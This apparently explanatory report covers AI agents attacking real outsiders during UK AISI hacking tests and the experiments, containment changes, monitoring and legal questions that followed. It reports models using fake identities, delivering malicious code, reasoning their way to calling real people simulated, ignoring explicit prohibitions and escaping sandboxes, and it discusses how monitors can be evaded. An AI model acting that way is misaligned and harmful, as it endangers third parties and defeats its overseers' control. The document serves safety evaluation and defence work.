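Whether the agent understood that its targets were real affects how testers should prevent a repeat. If it attacked because it thought they were not real, clearer information might have stopped it, but if it would have attacked anyway, clearer information is not enough.

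Before Mythos 5's release, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. These findings came from other tests, so they don't establish what the model understood in the July test.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published experiments on this question. Both restarted the main July run from chosen points, replaced the internet with simulated tools, and changed some of the model's input.

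### Resuming the attack with corrected notes

Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run just before the agent submitted its malicious code. Mythos 5 read a compaction summary of the work so far and continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator made up the results of its commands.

The original summary described real people as simulated. The researchers first replaced this with neutral wording, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some removed or corrected details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a staged project. Others stated that the agent had found the developers through a coincidental keyword match, that they were not authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. One stated that nothing in the simulated network used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag.

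The researchers ran 25 samples at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

With no clarifications, Mythos 5 usually gave the wrong answer. With about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would cause harm. But it kept attacking however many it was given, including in all 25 samples with all 16 clarifications.

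If someone had asked the agent about the maintainer in July, it would therefore probably have said he was part of the exercise. Correcting the agent then would probably not have stopped the attack.

A direct order prevented most of the attacks, whereas the 16 clarifications had prevented none. In an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the researchers told the model that the developers were real outsiders and that it must leave them alone and undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, or 12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%.

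These results are harder to interpret because the edited summaries were somewhat contradictory. They told the model that the developers were off limits but still contained a ranked list of next steps for attacking them. Mythos 5 noticed the contradictions while reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that a tester would normally put scope rules in the system prompt or the task prompt, where a model might give them more weight. They counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so not all of these samples included a completed hostile act.

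Mythos 5 was the most persistent of ten models, which together continued the attack in 42% of 2,250 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other Claude models Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. Models that stopped usually left the agent's earlier posts and files in place.

The mismatch between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

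One possible reason for the mismatch is that a hacking task doesn't prompt a model to think about harm the way a question about harm does. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In many of the other runs, the model may never have considered it. That would be carelessness more than a decision to hurt someone, but the risk to the maintainer would have been the same.

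### Weak arguments that the maintainer was simulated

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave detailed reasons for thinking he was not. The researchers identified 15 kinds of justification that were clearly invalid.

Mythos 5 most often cited a file called CLAUDE.md, in 90% of its responses. Programmers use this file to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took it as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, or as bait that the test's designers had planted.

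A piece of evidence supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. In the standard formula, the odds that the maintainer is simulated, after seeing the file, equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio:

probability of the file if he is simulated ÷ probability of the file if he is real

Many real programmers use coding assistants, so the file should barely change the odds. But Mythos 5 treated the file as if real programmers almost never had one.

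Another argument, in 34% of responses, was that the exercise had to be solvable. Mythos 5 reasoned that the designers needed a reliable and authorised way into the network, and would not make it depend on a stranger, so the maintainer must belong to the exercise. This is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Responsible designers would not want an agent to attack a stranger, which was a good reason for Mythos 5 to leave him alone.

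Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because it is convenient rather than because the evidence supports it. Anthropic had used the same term in August for one of two alignment problems behind that summer's incidents, the other being a willingness to take harmful actions.

Two findings support this explanation. All the invalid justifications the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave more such justifications than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause.

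Its answers also got worse as the attack went on. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it increasingly answered that he was simulated and that attacking him would help with the task. New evidence does not explain the change. The researchers used Opus 5 to assess what the agent had seen during these runs, and it found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence in six, and evidence for a connection in only one.

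In another experiment, the researchers told models to investigate and report whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that he was simulated, while the other models said in most runs that he was real. This is weaker evidence, because the investigation took place in a simulation and it is unclear what a careful model should have concluded.

The count of invalid justifications may also be somewhat unfair to Mythos 5. The researchers compiled their list from arguments they had seen models make, and Mythos 5 had made all but one of them, so the list might omit other models' mistakes. Reviewers who know the maintainer was real may also be quicker to spot a bad argument that he was simulated than a bad argument that he was real. Neither problem would explain why Mythos 5's answers became less accurate as an attack went on.

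The researchers suspect that training is responsible. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks may favour models that come to believe whatever lets them finish. AISI lacks the information about Anthropic's training it would need to check this.

### Anthropic's replays from earlier and later points

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also uses replays of the main run, but compares what happens when the model restarts at different stages. The figures here come from Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

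| Restart point | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | None | Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early | Its own reasoning notes that real people might be harmed | It began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late | None | It stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late | The transcript shows that the developers are real | It stopped by itself in 5% |

Anthropic hypothesizes that the attack had a kind of "momentum". A concern about harm made a big difference before Mythos 5 started, but information about its targets made almost none once the attack was under way.

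This fits AISI's results. AISI restarted the run after the agent had created a GitHub account and posted its planted bug report, so AISI's clarifications came at a stage where Mythos 5 rarely stopped, as Anthropic also found. If momentum is the right explanation, a check before an agent's first action against an outsider will be much more useful than a correction several hours later.

To get the early result, Anthropic inserted the concern into Mythos 5's own reasoning, so the model didn't have to think of it. In the real run in July, failing to think of it may have been much of the problem. The early result therefore doesn't mean that better evidence alone would have made the model hold back.

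Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It judged the overreach somewhat less severe, because the agent had tried permitted methods first and the faulty prompt had made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed with them. It judged the dishonesty worse, and had not seen social engineering like this against real people in any earlier incident or internal test.

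Anthropic's method has some of the same weaknesses as AISI's. A Claude model made up the tool results in the longer replays, and Anthropic relied on AI classifiers whose judgements it could not fully check by hand.

### One hundred new challenges

Replaying a single run cannot show how often models start such attacks in other situations. AISI therefore built a second test with 100 simulated hacking challenges, which *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) had described in September.

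In each challenge, the agent received a target, a list of permitted networks and a summary of earlier attempts, which had all failed. The summary suggested some next steps but did not mention a supply-chain attack. Another AI model, usually Opus 5, simulated everything the agent could reach, including GitHub and the people on it. The simulator could go back and correct its mistakes if the agent noticed them.

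The researchers then recorded how far each model went. An agent typically investigated an outside developer, then built and tested an attack, created a fake identity, tried to influence a human reviewer, and attempted to deliver malicious code. The table gives the share of runs in the October results that reached this last stage.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
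|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

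The July attack was therefore not a fluke that only Mythos 5 could produce. Six of the eight models attempted delivery at least once.

AISI gave the system that wrote the challenges guidance on which situations were likely to produce attacks on outsiders, and every run started after a long series of failures. The 60% figure therefore does not mean that Mythos 5 would attack an outsider in most hacking exercises. In July, only one of 43 Mythos 5 runs turned into a sustained campaign against the developers.

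Some of the lower figures are probably too low. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached its text-processing limit before using all its turns. It had created a fake identity in 27% of runs, so it might have attempted delivery more often if the limit had been higher.

A model's reason for stopping also affects how reassuring a low rate is. One Mythos 5 agent gave up on its plan because it could not get an email account or create a GitHub account. A model that stops because of obstacles like these might attack in an easier environment. Opus 5, by contrast, called one possible attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do".

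GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in AISI's first experiment but never attempted delivery in the second, most likely because it had much less to do in the first. Mythos 5 had already chosen the target, opened an account and written a plan, so GPT-5.5 only had to carry on. In the second experiment, GPT-5.5 had to come up with the attack and get past the obstacles to creating an account. Its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers of this kind.

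The two experiments also used different measures. Preparing an attack was enough to count in the first, while the headline figure for the second covers only attempts to deliver malicious code. Every model except Opus 5.5 sometimes built and tested an attack in the second experiment, so GPT-5.5's behaviour differed less between the two experiments than the 0% suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues do not make this comparison, and they did not run a version that would distinguish between the two explanations.

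### GPT-6 Astra and simulation awareness

AISI had first used the 100 challenges to test GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In the September results, Astra attempted delivery in 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which were off, would probably have blocked much of this activity.

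Souly and colleagues looked more closely at ten challenges in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing. In 82% of runs on these challenges, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. It always received the same automated reply, which was to proceed using its "best judgement". In 44% of runs, it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

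This is a fault in the test set-up as well as in the model. The automated reply is standard in AISI's evaluation software, but an agent that asks a sensible question should not get an answer that sounds like approval. A tester could easily change the reply to say that nobody has approved anything. But Astra also attacked in many runs without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

The Astra results are harder to interpret than the others because the model usually realised it was in a simulation, which is called simulation awareness. In the October results, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. If Astra attacked because it knew nobody could get hurt, the test may overstate how often it would attack real people.

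Several findings give good reason not to dismiss the results. Astra often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target that it had earlier called likely to be real. It also gave at least one false reason for suspecting a simulation, claiming that a string had to be fake because it was 63 characters long, when it had the correct 64.

A model can also make this mistake when everything around it is real, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI has found simulation awareness in 0.76% of the traffic from its models' internal use. This share is small, but a developer's agents may carry out very many tasks. AISI therefore recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated.

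### Better alignment or better at spotting tests

Newer Claude models have done much better than Mythos 5 in several different tests:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 100 challenges: attempted delivery | 60% | Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |
| Anthropic's replays from early points: began the attack | 83% | 0% to 13%, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
| Other Anthropic simulations: severely harmful actions | About 80% | Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
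| Deliberately weakened sandbox: used outside credentials or files | 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The third row comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, and the fourth from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI thinks the newer models may instead be better at recognising when they are being tested (evaluation awareness).

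Simulation awareness may lead a model to attack more freely than it would in real life, because it thinks its target is fake. Evaluation awareness has the opposite effect, since a model may behave better if it thinks somebody is checking its alignment.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs on AISI's challenges. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models were much more likely to recognise the test, both during the task and when asked. AISI found that models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack.

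The best argument that the improvement is real is that it appears in such different tests. The newer models also tended to explain that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly stopped because it hit an obstacle. But a model that suspects it is being tested might give the same explanations.

The improvement also varies a lot with the situation. Mythos 5.1 almost never completed an attack that it had to start itself, but it often continued the July attack when AISI had it take over halfway through. It may have learned to avoid starting such attacks without learning to stop one already under way.

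The results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, have not settled the disagreement. The model used outside credentials or files about as rarely as Opus 5.5, but it said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a UK government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That leaves very few cases for judging how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

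Researchers could compare only the runs in which a model never mentions a test, but this would not fully solve the problem. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was not always visible in what it wrote, and the same may be true of later models. Both explanations could be partly right. The newer models are probably better aligned than Mythos 5, but how much better they are outside tests is very uncertain.

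### How far written rules can contain an agent

AISI's July prompts did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, which raises the question of whether doing so would have prevented the attack. Souly and colleagues tested a similar instruction on GPT-6 Astra. In the ten challenges where the model most often strayed, they added a sentence ruling out every target that the instructions did not list as permitted. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%).

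That is a large improvement for one sentence, but it doesn't contain the model. An evaluator may run an agent dozens or hundreds of times, and a small risk in each run adds up. Even if a clear rule reduced the risk to 1% per run, there would be about a 35% chance of at least one attack in 43 runs, the number Mythos 5 had in July.

The July test also provides some evidence from outside a simulation. In ten Mythos 5 runs, the task prompt explicitly prohibited the intended route into the network by mistake. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent tried to attack that route anyway in seven of them, although an agent with no other way forward might suspect that the rule was a mistake. The attempts put no outsiders at risk, since the route was part of the exercise.

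Written rules are also least dependable when a tester most needs them, which is when an agent has run out of permitted options and has the most to gain from deciding that a rule doesn't apply. Mythos 5 was good at finding reasons why it was allowed to attack its targets. A network block works regardless of what the agent has concluded about them.

AISI has come to a similar view, writing in October that its test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". By then it had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

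## New limits on internet access and live monitoring

After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and test environments. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three and was resuming most of its evaluation work that week.

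The limits on internet access are the most important change, because they would have prevented everything the agents did to outsiders in July. They also seem to reduce realism less than AISI's original argument for open access implied. In December, AISI reported that two new models had solved its hardest range in every run they completed, so easy ranges currently limit its measurements more than restrictions on agents do.

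### AISI's pause and the October changes

The pause lasted about two months. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They also reviewed how AISI makes decisions about risk during an evaluation.

AISI continued some testing during the pause. It published its test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, three days before it announced that most work was resuming, so it probably did much of that research while other work was paused. The test was fully simulated, so it needed no real network.

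Under the new rules, AISI's agents have no internet access unless staff can justify it for a particular evaluation. AISI has also added layers to its sandboxes, and an AI model now monitors runs as they happen. Staff check that an agent can solve each task in the intended way.

AISI's 2025 sandboxing guidelines already let senior staff decide on network access case by case. The main difference is that internet access is now off by default, and someone has to argue for turning it on.

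AISI described these changes as the first phase of continuing work. It could resume "most evaluation activity", so some tests were still on hold at the start of October.

### What the changes would have done in July

All 19 unsanctioned actions took place on the live internet, so an agent without a connection would have had to break out of its sandbox to take any of them. A case-by-case review would probably have rejected open access, because neither range required it.

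The extra sandbox layers would have made no difference in AISI's July test, since no agent tried to break out. They matter more under the new rules, because an agent that is stuck on its task without internet access has a reason to look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did the same month. AISI can test the new layers with SandboxEscapeBench, a set of exercises it released in March to measure whether agents can escape their sandboxes. Extra layers take time and money to maintain but hardly affect realism, because the target network looks the same to the agent.

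A live monitor that knew the test's scope would have had several chances to stop the main Mythos 5 run before the agent submitted its malicious code. Stopping the run then would have spared Demir and the maintainer most of what followed. But a monitor reacts to what an agent has done or is about to do, so it is less dependable than having no internet connection.

On 23 July, two days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI published early lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally. Its own cyber tests had no comparable live monitor.

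Checking the tasks would have caught the mismatched prompts, though those prompts do not account for every unsanctioned action. The check makes the test slightly less realistic, since real attackers don't know in advance whether they can get into a target. It also removes situations in which the model cannot succeed. AISI has good reason to study how models behave in those situations, but it can do so deliberately in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt.

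### Ways to limit the network

The table lists several ways a tester can restrict an agent's internet access, the effect each would probably have had in July, and its drawbacks.

| Design | Probable effect in July | What the test loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network beyond the range | No contact with outsiders | Current documentation, and tools that nobody installed in advance | The agent has more reason to attack the sandbox |
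| Local copies of public services | Agents could have read GitHub projects but contacted nobody | Anything newer than the copy | The server holding the copies may offer a way out |
| List of permitted sites | No Tor or relay services, but possibly access to GitHub | Useful sites that nobody listed | Permitted sites may accept posts and messages |
| Read-only access | No new accounts, posts or emails | Material that requires a login | Hard to enforce |
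| Simulated internet | Only simulated people to deceive | Reliable evidence of whether an attack works | The agent may notice the simulation |

The list of permitted sites looks like the weakest limit for a test like July's, because testers would have been tempted to include GitHub, and the central attack would then still have been possible. Opening a GitHub account would have been harder, since it requires an email address and the list would have excluded most email providers. But Mythos 5 was good at getting round such obstacles, so testers could not rely on this one to stop it.

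A list of allowed sites helps with monitoring. The network blocks everything else by default, so each blocked request is a small warning, and staff can look at an agent that suddenly tries to reach a file-transfer service.

Read-only access is hard to enforce because encryption stops a simple network filter from telling whether an agent is reading a page or submitting a form. The tester therefore has to route the traffic through a service that decrypts and checks each request. Even a request to read a page can carry information out, and it can change something on a badly built site.

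Local copies avoid this problem because the agent reads a stored page and nothing it sends reaches the original site. They can also make scores easier to compare over time. Researchers keep publishing new flaws in old software, so a range connected to the live internet may get easier every month even if nobody changes it. A fixed copy gives every model the same information. The tester learns less from a fixed copy about what an attacker could do with today's information, but can update it and rerun the older models.

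Whichever design a tester chooses, the agent must not be able to change it. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on the summer's incidents, recommends enforcing network limits outside the machines that agents control. This would have been essential in July, because the main Mythos 5 agent had full administrator rights on its own machine and could have switched off any limits set there. The paper also recommends treating the servers that hold copies of software packages as security boundaries, because an agent can send them requests and look for flaws in them.

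*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) makes a related point using simulations based on the Hugging Face incident. Strong isolation gave the agents fewer opportunities to escape, but an agent with no intended internet access could still have an indirect route through a service the tester trusted. The study presents this as a practical lesson rather than a numerical forecast, which is sensible because the results of such simulations depend on the probabilities their designers choose.

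Limiting the network can also make a measurement more accurate. *RecreationWorld* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. An agent with internet access could download the original, so the benchmark blocks the network by default. In its web version, the agent can reach only the program it has to copy and the AI model. If an isolation check fails, the benchmark discards the run instead of lowering the model's score. AISI could use the same rule for hacking tests, where an agent that finds another agent's notes or a published solution is also no longer doing the intended task.

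A simulated internet, in which an AI model plays the part of the internet, can show whether an agent would try to attack a stranger. It measures hacking skill poorly, because the simulator determines whether an attack succeeds, whereas in a cyber range real software does. In the tests that Souly and colleagues ran on GPT-6 Astra, the simulator also needed extra tools to produce details such as hashes, the long strings that identify a file's exact contents.

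A closed network with local copies of documentation and tools is probably best for most capability tests. Testers could reserve read-only internet access for cases where a model seems to fail because it lacks current information, but they should first check the transcripts to confirm that this is the cause.

### Costs and limits of live monitoring

A monitor that ends runs automatically can distort the test's results through false alarms, which are especially common in hacking tests. The July runs averaged about 1,700 messages each. If a monitor wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, and every flag ended the run, more than 80% of runs that stayed in scope would end early. With one false alarm in 100,000 messages, about 2% would.

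A closed network makes this easier to manage. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026), a researcher at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, proposes relaxing selected safeguards inside the sandbox while an outer boundary stays in force. Lu argues that testers can then let an expected failure continue and see what the agent does next. They would stop the run if it could affect real people or systems, exceeded agreed limits, or became too hard to monitor.

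Strict limits on the network can give testers more freedom to study bad behaviour. If an agent on a closed network writes a deceptive email to a stranger, the email can't reach the stranger, so the tester can keep watching and learn how far the agent will take the deception. On the open internet, the tester has to stop the agent before it sends the email, and so never learns how far it would have gone.

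Lu also recommends keeping the monitor's findings from the agent, because an agent told that it has triggered an alarm may change its behaviour. But the agent then gets no correction, and it may still behave unnaturally if it infers that somebody is watching.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published on 2 December 2026, describes the usual way to monitor an AI agent as having another agent review its actions and reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's pre-release tests of models to track the properties this approach depends on. Many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

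In July, Mythos 5 wrote down its aim of making a fake review look independent, which made a monitor's job fairly easy. AISI shouldn't expect every future agent to state its aims so plainly. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* therefore recommends that monitors focus on actions and their effects, and use the agent's reasoning only as an additional signal. It also proposes a monitor that compares separate runs to find agents that share information or converge on the same outside target. Such a monitor might have caught the shared GitHub account, which could look unremarkable to somebody watching a single run.

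The response to an alarm also needs planning, because stopping an agent may not stop what it has started, such as a task scheduled for later or a program that keeps running. Lu proposes that the testing system record everything each agent starts, cancel all of it during a shutdown, and have an independent check confirm that nothing is still running. This requires reliable records, and if they are incomplete, a shutdown may interrupt unrelated work.

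Even a perfect shutdown cannot take back an email or remove a file from somebody else's website, as the July clean-up showed.

### Australia's guidance on tests with reduced safeguards

On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of AI hacking ability. It focuses on higher-risk tests, including those that give agents access to tools, passwords or networks, and those where testers have reduced or disabled a model's safeguards to see everything it can do. AISI's July test had all of these features.

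The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's later experiments support this warning, as models sometimes broke even explicit prohibitions.

It recommends four main actions, which would have helped to different degrees in July:

- **Threat modelling.** Testers should work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. This would probably have helped most, because a team that asked what an agent could do to strangers on GitHub would have had an obvious reason to restrict access.
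- **Limited permissions and short-lived credentials.** Testers should be able to revoke an agent's passwords and access keys quickly. This would have done little about the shared GitHub account, because an agent had created the account and its key without AISI's help.
- **Emergency shutdown tests.** Staff should practise isolating systems and stopping a test. In July, practice might have saved AISI minutes, but its main delay was in noticing the activity.
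- **Learning from incidents.** Testers should fix weaknesses and apply what they learn to later tests. This would have helped if AISI had used its earlier case of an impossible task to protect outsiders as well as itself.

The guidance covers securing the whole testing set-up, including the monitoring and the staff's procedures. It does not cover agents in ordinary commercial use, which the agency addresses in separate advice. That division makes sense for AISI but works less well for companies that use a model without cyber classifiers for real defensive work, because their agents carry some of the same risks outside a test.

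### Changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It found that it had largely depended on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that checks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops that action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

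Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope, a condition AISI's July set-up would have failed.

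Other, less obvious practices include asking the model to try to escape from the sandbox before testing starts, under close supervision and without internet access. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the instruction still makes sense but the claim is false, as it was in the tests at Irregular.

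These rules applied to cyber evaluations. According to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026), Anthropic restricted internet access for its internal evaluations in October after its models behaved dangerously, including by targeting government websites. Anthropic also planned to improve monitoring and report more often on its models' behaviour.

OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and the separation between its networks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal use of its leading models and on its most advanced training runs. The new system covers more of the company's work. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

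By late October, this system had four automated layers, followed by a human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI tests it on recordings of past incidents and on simulated attacks. An outside evaluator that uses a model through the developer's interface normally cannot inspect the model's internal activity, so AISI would need a developer's help to monitor it. Such monitoring might become important if models' written reasoning gets less informative.

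### Whether AISI can still measure hacking ability

AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones". AISI built it in consultation with the NCSC as part of a series of harder ranges, and did not plant a route for agents to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

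AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

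AISI published these results two months after it tightened its rules. It was still assessing GPT-6 Astra before release in September, so it very likely tested the later GPT-6.2 Astra under the new rules. If those runs had no open internet access, as is now the default, the restriction did not hide the model's ability, because the model could not have scored higher.

Sol's failure is harder to interpret. The newer models may be much better at hacking, and the gap is so large that this is the most likely explanation. But Sol might have got further with current documentation. AISI could find out by rerunning Sol on the range with read-only access or a recent local copy. Comparing network settings this way would be more useful than arguing further about realism.

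The bigger problem is that AISI can no longer use Zero Energy to tell the best models apart. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 76% (the lower end of the 95% interval) to nearly 100%, and a better model would get the same score. AISI could still compare how long the models take or how much they cost to run, but it will need a harder range to learn much about their limits.

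Thesis9 points out that the range had no security team watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An active defender would make the test more realistic without putting anyone outside it at risk. The set-up error shows that checking whether an agent can solve a task is not enough, because the task may be easier than the tester intended.

A closed range may have another drawback if it makes a test easier to recognise. In its April experiment with OpenClaw, AISI found that the agent could work out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, and warned that this could change its behaviour. A model might perform badly on purpose. The two Astra models can't have done so on Zero Energy, because they got full marks, but a low score from another model would leave the possibility open.

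Zero Energy also shows a conflict between AISI's new rules and its need for harder tests. Staff can check an ordinary range by following the intended solution, but Zero Energy has no planted route to follow. Until GPT-6 Astra solved it, an agent stuck there could have been in much the same position as the agents in July, with a difficult task and no known way to complete it. AISI could reduce the pressure on agents by telling them the range may have no solution and letting them stop and report what they tried. It would still need to keep the network closed, because some agents will keep looking for another way in.

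## Permission, law and duties when a test can reach outsiders

A closed network avoids most questions about permission, because an agent that cannot contact outsiders doesn't need their consent. For the July test, the developers allowed AISI to run their models without classifiers, and AISI was free to attack its own ranges. But neither AISI nor the developers could consent for GitHub, Demir or the maintainer.

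A reasonable rule is that a test may use an outside system only in ways its owner offers to the public, unless the owner has agreed to more. Reading documentation and downloading a free tool would normally be fine. Whether the test could involve opening an account would depend on the website's terms. Breaking in, sending malware or deceiving people would require explicit permission from someone entitled to give it.

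### What a penetration tester gets in writing

Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their systems. Before the work starts, the client signs an authorisation and agrees on rules of engagement with the tester. The client can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. The imaginary shipping company could let a tester attack its customer database, but not the private email of the programmer who wrote its website software. If another firm hosts the website, the tester may need that firm's permission too.

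| Item | Ordinary penetration test | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The owner of each target agrees | AISI controlled the simulated networks, but no outsider had agreed |
| Targets | A list, with everything else off limits | Named networks and a few exclusions, but nothing about outsiders |
| Methods | Agreed in advance, usually with separate approval for deceiving staff | Suggested hacking tools, but no rule on social engineering |
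| Times | Agreed dates and hours | The main run continued overnight, and the first unsanctioned action came on a Saturday |
| Contact | A named person on each side who can stop the work | AISI staff could stop the runs, but outsiders did not know AISI was involved |

If a hired tester's attack alarms a company's security staff, they can phone the tester. Demir had nobody to phone, because the agent was using invented names. If AISI had told GitHub about the test beforehand, GitHub would at least have known whom to call when it suspended an agent's account. GitHub might also have objected, which would have been useful to know before the test started.

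Written rules work fairly well for human testers partly because a tester who ignores them could be fired or prosecuted. An AI agent faces neither consequence, so the people running the test need to enforce as much of the authorisation as they can with technical controls, such as a network that reaches only the listed targets and a timer that ends the run.

### The Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is the UK's main law against hacking. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function if:

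- the person intends to get access to a program or data on any computer, or to enable such access
- that access is unauthorised
- the person knows at the time that it is unauthorised

Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from anybody who does. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so somebody who emailed the maintainer malware to steal his passwords could be guilty even if the maintainer never opened it.

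The Act is awkward to apply to an agent's unplanned attack because it requires a person, not a piece of software, to have the necessary intention and knowledge. AISI's staff started the runs, but they seem to have intended access only to their own ranges. Section 1 would be hard to apply unless somebody at AISI knew that an agent was attacking an outsider and let it continue.

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or its data, and it also applies to people who cause such acts. Recklessness about the damage is enough, which makes the section seem more suitable for careless testing, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. A tester who should have foreseen an attack but didn't would therefore probably fall outside both sections.

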